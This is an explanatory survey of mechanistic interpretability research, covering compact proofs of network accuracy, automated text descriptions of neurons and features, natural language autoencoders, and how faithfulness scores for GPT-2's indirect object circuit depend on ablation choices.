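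The estimate was 0.99992, against a true value of 0.99990. For comparison, the cubic proof certified an average of 91.4 per cent on lists of ten numbers, though that figure is the share of correct answers and allows repeated numbers. Wu also tested 100 versions of the network with random noise added to the weights. The estimates for these were on average about 2.5 percentage points too high, whereas a valid lower bound can never exceed the true value.

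The estimate is accurate, but that doesn't make it a good explanation. Wu hadn't calculated the estimate's total surprise but strongly suspected that it was too high for a network with so few parameters. Running the network on 10,000 random inputs, as Wu did to check the noisy versions, also gives a good figure for average performance, so estimators would be more useful for failures too rare to appear in a sample. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since described a plan to detect structure as training adds it to a model and give that structure to the estimator as advice.

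Gross thinks proofs for the structured parts of a network could be combined with sampling or default assumptions for the parts that look random. This would lose the absolute guarantee but might avoid most of the error build-up. Nobody had worked out the resulting bounds at the time of the interview.

### How far compact proofs have scaled

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied the method to networks with one hidden layer that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 such rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible pairs. Two earlier teams had explained such networks in different ways. In one explanation, the coset account, each neuron responds identically to all the rearrangements in a family.

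Wu and colleagues found more structure. In their account, the weights describe a set of evenly spaced points, and each rearrangement moves the points onto one another. The verifier builds an ideal network that follows this account exactly. Because the ideal network is symmetric, one run is enough to find how far the right answer leads every wrong one. The verifier then calculates an upper limit on how much the real network can differ from the ideal and counts the inputs on which the lead is larger than that limit.

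On 100 trained networks, the proof ran about three times faster than brute force. It certified at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of them, but the average was 50.4 per cent because it certified nothing for most of the others. When the team inspected the weights, they found that another 45 networks departed from the proposed structure, which explained many of these failures. For the 55 that matched it, the average bound was 91.7 per cent.

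The coset account yielded a bound of zero on every network, even though earlier causal interventions had supported it. Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network for which the account could not be true, and the results still appeared to support it. In this case, the proof was the more demanding test. But a bound of zero doesn't refute an explanation. The coset account contains true observations, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the worst-case assumptions in their translation of it may have been stricter than necessary.

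In a related study, Chun Hei Yip, Gross and others examined a network that adds numbers that wrap around, as on a clock face. They found that its non-linear steps approximate the area under a curve by adding up narrow strips, and they used this to bound the network's errors with little computation. A project led by Louis Jaburi planned to fine-tune networks until they match their explanations, which would remove some of the noise. *Evaluating Explanations* listed the project as forthcoming in 2025 and described finding informative bounds for much larger models as an open problem.

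The most recent attempt to handle larger models uses crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on all of a network's layers together. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as combinations of a few items, or features, from a large dictionary. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies writing each proof by hand as the main bottleneck and proposes crosscoders as a way around it. A verifier could then check features and pairs of features instead of every input, if it could bound how strongly the features interact. In the 2025 interview, Gross expected that complete bounds of this kind would almost certainly be vacuous unless the dictionary had nearly as many features as the dataset had examples. The project's nearer aim was to use the error terms to find interactions that the crosscoder misses. The 2026 paper leaves the formal proof for one of its examples to future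 work.

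## Text descriptions of neurons, tested by prediction and by intervention

A proof about even a tiny transformer takes millions of operations, while the shortest explanation in common use is a phrase describing when a single neuron is active. A neuron here is one of the numbers inside an MLP layer, and its value is computed anew at every token. A typical description, "Days of the week", takes 128 bits at eight bits per character, provided the reader knows English.

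### Scoring a description by prediction

The standard way to write and grade such descriptions comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023). They used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) set out the steps in *Automated Interpretability*. GPT-4 reads excerpts that strongly activated the neuron and writes a short description. A simulator, also GPT-4, then receives only the description and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

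Most of the 2023 descriptions scored badly. OpenAI reported just over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, about a third of one per cent of the total. The average was about 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), and scores fell in later layers. Scores were low partly because a neuron may respond to several unrelated things. When Bills and colleagues searched layer 10 for weighted combinations of neurons that were easy to describe, the average score in that layer rose from 0.147 to 0.718.

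A description can also score highly when it is partly wrong. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and the description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The scoring text consists of five excerpts that strongly activate the neuron and five random ones. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5 per cent chance that the sample includes a counterexample. The research group EleutherAI likewise criticises the method for favouring descriptions that are too broad.

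The length of the excerpts also affects the scores. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) compares scores on stored snippets with scores on natural stretches of text. Of 49 features, 44 scored higher on the snippets because the snippets were shorter. The rankings were fairly similar (a correlation of 0.73), so using snippets inflates the scores more clearly than it changes which descriptions look best.

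Bills and colleagues also designed a causal score. They replace the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones during a run, measure how far the model's output moves, and compare that with the movement when they fix the neuron at its average:

ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with average activation).

If the simulated values move the output by 0.02 and the average moves it by 0.10, the score is 0.8. Calculating this score takes a lot of compute, so the team mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

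But even a perfect ablation score shows only that the description predicts the activity closely enough for the rest of the network to behave as before. It doesn't show what the activity is for. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might cause the next word to start with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences. The description "active on full stops" would get the same ablation score in both cases.

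### The test by Huang and colleagues

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, put the GPT-4 descriptions through two harder tests. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons that, by their count, scored at least 0.8.

In their observational mode, a description is treated as a claim that the neuron is active on all the strings it covers and on no others. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence. The team also searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron. Precision, the share of fitting strings on which the neuron was active, averaged 0.64. Recall, the share of activating strings that fit the description, averaged 0.50. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored zero, so the descriptions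 do contain information about their neurons.

GPT-4 described one neuron as responding to "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", but the neuron was about equally active on "drastic" and "major". Another, described as responding to days of the week, was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and was often inactive on days without that word in front. Within the sample, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, but every neuron in the sample had an original score between 0.8 and 1, a narrow range that makes a correlation hard to detect.

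The intervention mode tests whether the network uses the neuron to carry the concept. It uses interchange interventions, but matches the neuron to an English phrase instead of a variable in an algorithm. For example, GPT-2 XL correctly completes "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron carries the year, giving it the value it had on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001.

Few people would expect one neuron to carry a whole concept, so Huang and colleagues also swapped sets of neurons. They chose six concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, with two tasks for each concept and 256 pairs of prompts per task. For each layer or group of layers, they ranked the neurons by how confidently GPT-4's descriptions matched the concept, then swapped the top 1 per cent, the top 6 per cent, and so on up to all of them. They compared this ranking with a random ranking and one based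 on how closely each neuron's activity followed the concept in the test prompts.

On every task except numbers, neurons picked by description had about as much effect as neurons picked at random. Neurons picked by their measured activity had far more effect than either. In the first layer, the best 20 per cent accounted for 80 per cent of the causal effect. Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

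The comparison is somewhat harsh on the descriptions for two reasons. The activity ranking had the large advantage of using the test prompts themselves, and some concepts are rare in the descriptions. Only 0.3 per cent of descriptions mention time expressions, so most neurons in the top 1 per cent would have descriptions that don't. Rarity doesn't explain the results for verbs (9 per cent) or locations (4 per cent), where the descriptions also did no better than chance. The descriptions would have given an engineer almost no help in choosing which neurons to edit.

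### How an accurate prediction can miss the role

Suppose a toy model reads a sentence and completes a price, in euros if the sentence is about France and in dollars otherwise. One neuron, N, is 1 on every test sentence about France and 0 on the rest. The description "mentions of France" predicts N's activity perfectly, with a correlation of 1. The model could still be wired in any of these ways.

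| Wiring | Price after silencing N alone | Experiment that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| N alone sets the currency | dollars | the same one |
| N responds to French words such as "rue", which occur in all the test sentences about France; another neuron sets the currency | euros | take out the French words: N falls to 0, the price stays in euros |
| N pushes towards euros, a later neuron M copies N and pushes back equally hard, and a neuron P also pushes towards euros | euros | silence N but hold M at 1: dollars |
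| N, P and Q all respond to France, and any two of them are enough for euros | euros | silence N and P together: dollars |

In the wiring with M, the score for euros is N − M + P, and the model needs a score of at least 1. Normally the score is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. Silencing N also silences M, its copy, so the score is 0 − 0 + 1 = 1 and nothing changes. The score falls to 0 − 1 + 1 = 0 only if the researcher holds M at its old value while silencing N.

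Silencing N alone has no effect in three of the four networks, although N is irrelevant to the currency in only one of them. So a null result for one neuron doesn't prove that its description is wrong about the neuron's role. Swapping larger sets of neurons, as Huang and colleagues did, handles cases where several neurons share the work, but it can still miss cancellation if the set contains both N and M.

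The same ambiguity appears in language models. *ADAG* (2026) automatically groups and labels neurons, then tests the labels by setting each group to zero. On one prompt, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 per cent, and silencing most groups individually hardly changed the answer. Silencing the group labelled "Dallas Texas" cut "Austin" to 52.7 per cent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent, while silencing "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer. Those two labels predicted a causal effect. For the other groups, the test can't show whether the label is wrong or another part of the network compensated for the loss.

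### Describing what a feature does to the output

The gap between how well descriptions predict activations and how well they predict the effects of interventions has narrowed since 2023, though less than it appears from the scores. The main change is that researchers now describe what a feature does to the output as well as what activates it. Most have also moved from neurons to sparse autoencoder features, which tend to be easier to describe.

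*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active on sentences about business competition. Amplifying it makes the model write about war. Neither topic describes the feature well alone, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

They test the two halves separately. For the input side, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passes if the first five produce a higher average activation. For the output side, they force the feature to a high value while the model continues an open-ended prompt such as "I think", then do the same with two random features. A judge model then picks which of the three sets of text fits the description, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

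Descriptions written from activating excerpts generally did better on the input test and worse on the output test than those written from the words the feature promotes, often by a wide margin. Combining both kinds of evidence worked best on both tests. Even these descriptions passed the output test only about 66 per cent of the time for residual-stream features and 45 to 50 per cent for MLP features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also report that Paulo and colleagues found a negative correlation in 2024 between several prediction scores and a score based on intervention. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding that the correlation score tracks the ablation score, because the ablation score doesn't require anyone to predict the effect on the output.

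Later methods do better on the same test. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to prefer descriptions from which another model could write text that strongly activates the feature. In five of the six layers tested, these descriptions passed the output test 68 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with 57 to 69 per cent for the default descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website that uses a version of the 2023 method. In the sixth layer, the figures were 38 and 33 per cent, close to guessing. The training rewarded only prediction, so better prediction may bring some causal accuracy with it. But the model also received the vector that the feature adds to the network's activations. This vector carries information about the feature's effects, so it could explain part of the improvement.

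A more direct approach is to let an agent run the experiments. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that can try out inputs, amplify a feature, inspect which words become more likely, and revise its description up to ten times. It scored 91.4 per cent on inputs and 66.7 per cent on outputs. The output score measures how much of the increase in word scores the description covers, with a penalty for words that the feature suppresses. A simpler method from Gur-Arieh and colleagues scored 27.8 per cent on the same measure.

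Some of that advantage comes from the agent seeing its scores and revising until it passes. It also used about 157 times as many tokens per feature as the simpler method. Still, a second judge model matched 87.1 per cent of the pass-or-fail decisions on outputs, so biases particular to one judge model probably don't explain the result.

Among features with reliable descriptions of both input and output, 70.7 per cent had different meanings for the two. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that is active on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely". A one-phrase label for such a feature has to leave out one of the two meanings, so part of the gap comes from keeping labels short.

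These output tests are also less demanding than the test on GPT-2 XL. Forcing a feature to a high value shows what it can make the model write, whereas Huang and colleagues swapped in values that occur on ordinary inputs and tested whether the model relied on them. A feature could pass the amplification test and still make no difference at the strengths it normally reaches. The tests also evaluate descriptions of different kinds of units, so the difference between the 2023 result and the 2026 scores doesn't measure progress.

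### Rebuilding activations from text

Another approach describes everything active in a layer at one token, rather than a single neuron. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, work done at Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation vector into a few short paragraphs, and the second estimates the vector from those paragraphs alone. Both are trained to reduce the squared difference between the original vector and the estimate.

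For three Claude models, the rebuilt vectors captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variance, up from 30 to 40 per cent after a warm-up on ordinary summaries of the preceding text, before the joint training. Most of the information used to rebuild the vectors seems to be in the readable meaning of the descriptions, because paraphrasing them or translating them into French caused only small losses. This resembles the two-part code, with the description as the hypothesis and the remaining error as the correction, except that the score doesn't count the length of the description or the large model needed to decode it.

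A text can allow accurate reconstruction of an activation without truly describing what the activation does. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the text only has to identify the activation. For example, if the text repeated the original prompt, the second model could process the prompt again and recover the vector, but a reader would learn nothing about how the model uses it. In practice, the texts also contain many false claims about the prompt. Deleting a true claim usually hurts reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

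Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore added interventions. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, and the text description for the end of the first line indicated a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit references to mouse ones, reconstructed the activations from both versions of the text, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. In another experiment, they changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in a text about even numbers, and the model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change to its activations.

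These edits show that the text can point to a direction that affects behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept this but argue that the second experiment can't distinguish a belief about rewards from a representation of the instructions, because both would respond to the edit in the same way. The method has still had practical successes. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, the texts suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker, and the team then found faulty training data that fitted this explanation.

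Better reconstruction also doesn't reliably bring better causal information. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model, in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They planted misleading hints in multiple-choice questions and asked a judge to decide from the text whether a hint had caused a wrong answer. They checked the judge's decisions by removing the hint and seeing whether the answer changed. The judge's accuracy improved during the first 100 training steps and then levelled off, while reconstruction kept improving for another 400. Performance on two other tests, which covered hidden steps in mathematics and the period in which a book was written, rose early and then fell.

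Bazzani and Mossing also cite a 2026 result from Karvonen and colleagues on predicting whether editing a prompt will change a model's behaviour. Several methods that read activations, including this one, did no better than a baseline that read only the transcript. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done on a different prompt. If so, even a faithful description of them could not provide that information.

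## The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 and how its score depends on the ablation

A circuit is a claim about how the parts of a network work together to produce an answer, which a description of one neuron leaves open. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit in a language model, which GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. "John" is the subject and has already appeared twice.

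GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Before it computes probabilities, the model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. Wang and colleagues measured the logit difference, the logit of the indirect object (the right name) minus the logit of the subject (the wrong name). It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts built from 15 sentence templates. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit on 99.3 per cent of prompts.

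### Twenty-six heads in seven groups

The proposed algorithm has three steps: find the names in the sentence, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. To find the heads that carry it out, the researchers worked backwards from the output. They replaced what one head sends to a later part of the model with what it sends on a prompt with three different names, and looked for the heads where this changed the logit difference most.

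At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads attend to the first "John" and pass on its position. Induction Heads get the same information indirectly, using the output of Previous Token Heads, which copy information about "John" to the token after it. At the end of the prompt, S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) read this information and make the Name Mover Heads attend less to "John". The Name Mover Heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

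The other two groups fit the algorithm less neatly. Negative Name Mover Heads lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps to guard against confident mistakes. The researchers found the Backup Name Mover Heads when they ablated all the Name Mover Heads and the logit difference dropped by only 5 per cent, because eight other heads were now copying the name.

Picking 26 heads out of 144 takes about 95 bits, so the explanation is short, but it covers only attention. The researchers left the MLPs running when they tested the circuit, and the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

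### Three criteria and the 87 per cent

Wang and colleagues ran the circuit on its own by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average over "ABC" prompts, which use the same templates but contain three unrelated names. The averages keep the information that a name should come next, but not which name it is or that one name occurs twice.

Their first criterion, faithfulness, asks whether the circuit does the task as well as the model. If F(M) is the model's average logit difference and F(C) the circuit's, the gap between them should be small. It was 0.46, which gives the figure by which people usually cite the study:

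logit difference recovered = F(C) / F(M) × 100 = 3.10 / 3.56 × 100 = 87 per cent.

Completeness asks whether the circuit includes everything the model uses for the task. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and needs only one of them. Either one alone is faithful, but an explanation that mentions only one is missing half the mechanism. The researchers therefore remove the same set of heads K from both the circuit and the model, and require

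|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

to be small for every possible K. In the example, if K is the whole of the first circuit, nothing remains of the explanation while the model still works.

Minimality is the criterion that every head in the circuit is needed. A head passes if removing it substantially changes the circuit's score after some set of other heads has already been removed. Every head passed, although for some the change was only about 1 per cent of the model's logit difference.

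The completeness results were worse. Random sets and whole groups of heads produced small gaps, but a search that added heads to K one at a time to maximise the gap reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. A smaller circuit, without the Backup and Negative heads, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1. It beats the published circuit on brevity and faithfulness, so the case for the published circuit depends on completeness. The published circuit did better on random sets, but the search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

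### Six choices behind every ablation

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) asked how much scores like the 87 per cent depend on how researchers run the test. They list six choices that define an ablation. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made all six choices the same way.

| Choice | Options | Effect on the question |
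|---|---|---|
| Granularity | layers, heads, neurons, features | how finely the explanation divides the model |
| Component | node, edge, branch | whether a part matters, one connection between parts, or one whole path from input to output |
| Value | zero, noise, a mean, the value on another prompt | which information disappears and which remains |
| Token positions | all, or only specified ones | whether a part matters anywhere or at one particular word |
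| Direction | spoil a normal run, or repair an altered one | whether performance should survive or return |
| Set | the circuit, or everything else | whether the test removes the explanation or isolates it |

The last two choices combine into four tests, which apply the distinction between necessary and sufficient parts to a whole circuit.

Two of these tests, spoiling everything outside the circuit in a normal run and restoring the circuit in an altered one, measure how closely the circuit matches the model. The first is the stricter test of whether the circuit is enough, because it confines the signal to the circuit. In the second, the restored signal can also travel through parts outside the circuit.

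### The same circuit at 87 and 150 per cent

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections, or edges, but tested it by ablating heads. That test leaves every connection between the 26 heads in place, including some that aren't in the circuit, such as those directly from the Previous Token Heads to the Name Mover Heads. When Miller and colleagues also removed these extra connections, the score rose to close to 150 per cent, according to *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, a blog post that accompanies their paper. They find this result especially worrying because this test best matches the original hypothesis.

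Ablating with values from individual ABC prompts gave lower scores than ablating with means, though the difference was statistically clear only for heads, not for edges. Ablating at every token position, rather than only those the circuit specifies, also lowered the scores. Depending on the combination of these choices, the score could be above 100 per cent or below zero. A score below zero means that the isolated circuit ranked the wrong name above the correct one.

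The score also depends on how many prompts are used to compute the mean. The original test averaged over around seven prompts per template, and the score rose steadily as Miller and colleagues added more. In their own runs, about four prompts were enough to reproduce the 87 per cent score. They suspect that a mean over so few prompts still contains some information about particular names and pushes the model towards particular wrong answers, while a mean over more prompts only removes information.

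The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the percentage is calculated. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so averaging first gives a score of 100 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200, which average to 137.5. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues consider it more natural to calculate the percentages first, which gave substantially higher scores. But that method can produce extreme percentages when the model's difference is close to zero. If the model's difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the prompt scores 10,000 per cent, and some real prompts scored even higher.

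Division by small numbers explains only part of the spread between prompts. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) compared the outputs of the circuit and the model using KL divergence, which involves no such ratio. They looked for the prompts on which the two differed most and found that the circuit failed to match the model's behavior even on ordinary sentences from the task.

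### Two more circuits under other ablations

Miller and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a circuit for completing docstrings, the notes that describe a function in a computer program. The model, a four-layer transformer without MLPs, has to supply the name of the next argument. In the original test, which swapped in values for whole heads, the circuit gave the right answer on 58 per cent of prompts, compared with 56 per cent for the full model. When Miller and colleagues swapped edges instead, the score changed greatly, and using means for the edges raised it again. Restricting the circuit to its stated token positions made the score drop sharply, which suggests that much of the model's computation happens at positions the explanation leaves out.

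Circuit scores in newer models show similar swings when the ablation changes. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B that work when the ablation uses swapped values but score 0.00 when it uses means. A docstring circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92 with means.

The third circuit that Miller and colleagues tested recalls whether a named athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Ablating the whole model with mean values reduces accuracy to chance, about 33 per cent. Using values from a prompt about an athlete in another sport reduces it to 0 per cent, both for the circuit alone and for the fully ablated model, because those values promote a wrong answer. This doesn't refute the original study, which aimed to find where the model recalls the sport. Removing the circuit destroyed performance with either kind of value.

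### Why a score above 100 per cent is a warning

A circuit that scores 150 per cent separates the two names more strongly than the full model does. This is an error in the explanation, even though it would be an improvement at the task, because the circuit leaves out something in the model that reduces the difference. Scores above and below 100 per cent can also cancel in an average, so an average of 87 per cent can result from large errors in both directions.

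The test itself sometimes helps the circuit. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) added short sentences about Mary to the prompt, so that her name also occurred more than once. The three-step algorithm discards every repeated name, so it should then fail. The model did get worse, but the circuit did not.

| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Score |
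|---|---|---|---|
| Mary once, John twice | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Mary twice, John twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Mary three times, John twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

Nainani and colleagues traced the high score to an unintended effect of the ablation. In the isolated circuit, the heads that detect duplicates receive intact signals only from the second "John". The ablation replaces the signals from every other word with averages, so these heads don't detect that "Mary" is repeated too. In the full model, one S-Inhibition Head divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the circuit it concentrates on "John", so the Name Mover Heads can copy "Mary".

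### How the ablation sets part of the task

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task a circuit has to perform. If the other heads output zero, the circuit has to determine both that a name should come next and which name it should be. If they output their ABC means, those means already supply the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to determine which one. The best circuit for one of these tasks may therefore not be the best for the other, even though the sentences are the same.

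One example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes what proportion of the letters so far are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. Swapping in its value from another input changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary, but setting it to zero destroys information the program needs. Whether the connection belongs in the "true" circuit depends on whether working out positions is part of the task.

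A commenter on the blog post replied that a clear enough question always has a correct ablation, and Miller's team agreed that this was their point. They also accepted that averages over ordinary web text would have much the same effect as zeros on this task. A description of a mean ablation therefore needs to include what the mean is taken over.

The replacement value can also insert false or contradictory information into the rest of the model. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, which removes information about the prompt. To reduce spoofing, they set a component's output to the constant that does the least damage. For the median component on the indirect object task, this constant did 33 per cent as much damage as the mean, 18 per cent as much as a value from another prompt and 11 per cent as much as zero.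 Most of the damage that the usual methods attribute to a missing component therefore comes from the replacement value.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) bears on the Backup heads, which seemed to switch on when the Name Mover Heads were missing. The paper treats each ablation as a point on a scale where 1 is the original signal, 0 is no signal, and −1 is the signal's value for the opposite answer. Where zero and mean ablation fall on this scale depends on the data. The method could be applied to ten heads of the indirect object circuit. For seven of them, the contribution to the answer changed along a straight line as the signal weakened, and all seven pushed against the signal. For example, a head that contributes 0.2 − 0.5 × signal takes 0.3 off the model's score in a normal run and adds 0.2 once the signal is gone. Such a head can look like a backup that switches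 on after the ablation, even though it follows the same formula in both cases.

The choice of replacement value matters less when the experiment suits the question. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compared ways of finding the Backup heads, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Removing one head at a time scored between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on the replacement value. The paper's own method, which ranks heads by their effect when others are also missing, scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four values tested.

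The number of heads can even depend on the intervention. He and colleagues gave some of GPT-2 small's heads, at the last token only, the outputs they had on a prompt with a different answer. Three heads were enough to make the model prefer that answer more than 90 per cent of the time. This is consistent with the figure of 26, because the earlier heads have already detected the repeated name by the last token, and the swapped outputs include the result of that computation. He and colleagues also show that small samples easily mislead. When the best set of heads fell half a percentage point short of the required success rate, an estimate from 100 prompts wrongly passed it 38 per cent of the time.

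### Testing the circuit against random ones

A percentage is hard to judge without knowing what a poor circuit would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria into statistical tests for a fixed circuit, using values from altered prompts. Three of the tests are strict:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the model should each outperform the other on about half of the prompts, with a tolerance of ten percentage points.
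- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the performance of the full model.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

The indirect object circuit fails all three tests. Two circuits compiled from known programs pass them all, so passing is possible. But the equivalence test is strict. A circuit that recovered 99 per cent of the logit difference on every prompt would fail it, because the full model would score higher every time.

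The failure on minimality also doesn't contradict the earlier pass, because the tests differed. Wang and colleagues tested heads, and could first remove other heads that might compensate for the one being tested. Shi and colleagues tested single edges with the rest of the circuit in place. They could delete about 20 per cent of the edges with little effect on faithfulness.

The circuit does well on two less strict tests that compare it with random circuits. It is significantly more faithful than random circuits containing up to 90 per cent of the model's edges, and removing it does more harm than removing a random circuit of the same size. The second result should be interpreted cautiously, because removing the circuit also did more harm than removing the whole model. That difference disappeared when Shi and colleagues used zeros instead of swapped values, and they attribute it to artefacts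 of the prompts that supplied those values.

### An unreliable circuit or an imprecise claim

The comparison with random circuits suggests that nobody stated precisely enough what the circuit was supposed to do, rather than that the circuit is unreliable. The differences between ablations also support this reading, because replacing activations with zeros, means or swapped values changes the task. With the MLPs intact and the other heads at their ABC means, the 26 heads do produce most of the average logit difference.

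Imprecision doesn't explain all of the circuit's problems, though. Wang and colleagues specified the connections, and the test that follows their specification gives a score close to 150 per cent. In their own search, they also found large gaps in completeness without changing the ablation. Variengien, a co-author of the 2022 paper, later described the circuit as probably one of the best small sets of paths for explaining the high logit difference, but added that many more paths matter and are hard to describe briefly.

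The model's mistakes help separate the two readings, because they show whether the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour or only solves the task. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found that the model answered 884 of 100,000 prompts wrongly. On a scale where an empty circuit scores 0 and the full model 1, the 26 heads scored 0.956 with means and 0.644 with swapped values. With means, the circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99.5 per cent of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2 per cent of those it got wrong. There are only two names to choose from, so the circuit answered correctly on the other 84.8 per cent of the model's errors.

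Swapped values raised agreement on errors to 40.6 per cent, but agreement on correct answers fell to about 91 per cent. A circuit that makes more mistakes will share more of the model's mistakes by chance. Circuits found for the same task by an automatic method called Edge Pruning had a near-perfect average score of 1.002 with swapped values, but reproduced only 17.6 per cent of the model's errors.

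These heads are therefore largely enough to make GPT-2 small prefer the right name on average, but they don't explain why it chooses the name it does on a particular prompt. Zhang and colleagues recovered much of what was missing by adding 63 combinations of head and token position to the circuit. On 26,000 new prompts, the circuit's agreement with the model on errors rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, while agreement on correct answers slipped from 99.3 to 98.9 per cent. Random additions of the same kind raised agreement on errors to 41.3 per cent at most. Some of the added heads carry information about the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced that information with its value for the word "snack", the circuit returned to the right name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors.

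Despite this improvement, the larger circuit would score worse under the two-part code on a sample of that size. Specifying which 63 of the 3,574 candidates to add takes about 450 bits. The larger circuit matches the model on 137 more errors but 106 fewer correct answers, which leaves 31 fewer mismatches to list and saves only about 190 bits. The model errs so rarely that an explanation can fail to reproduce nearly all of its mistakes and still have the shorter total description.

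## Whether automatic circuit discovery finds the same circuit twice

Wang and colleagues traced the indirect object circuit by hand, one group of heads at a time. Automatic methods instead score every connection, or edge, by its effect on the output, average the scores over many prompts, and keep the edges with the highest averages. The resulting circuit depends on the model, but also on the choice of prompts, scoring method and cut-off. If a small change in any of these choices produces a different circuit, it is unclear which circuit, if either, describes the model.

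### How the methods score an edge

Each task supplies pairs of prompts, one normal and one altered. In subject–verb agreement, for example, the normal prompt "The keys on the cabinet" needs a plural verb, and the altered prompt "The key on the cabinet" needs a singular one. Activation patching computes an edge's exact score by giving that edge alone its value from the altered prompt and measuring how far the output moves. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so scoring them all on 1,000 pairs takes more than 32 million runs.

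Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates all the scores for a pair from two ordinary runs and one backward pass. The backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, gives each edge's gradient, which is how steeply the output changes as the edge's value changes. The estimate is

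score = (value on altered prompt − value on normal prompt) × gradient on normal prompt.

This assumes that the output changes linearly, although it usually doesn't. In a small docstring model, the estimates accounted for only 27 per cent of the variation in the exact scores and were about twice as large as they should have been. Even so, Syed and colleagues' method was better overall at recovering circuits that people had found by hand than an older automatic method that used real patching.

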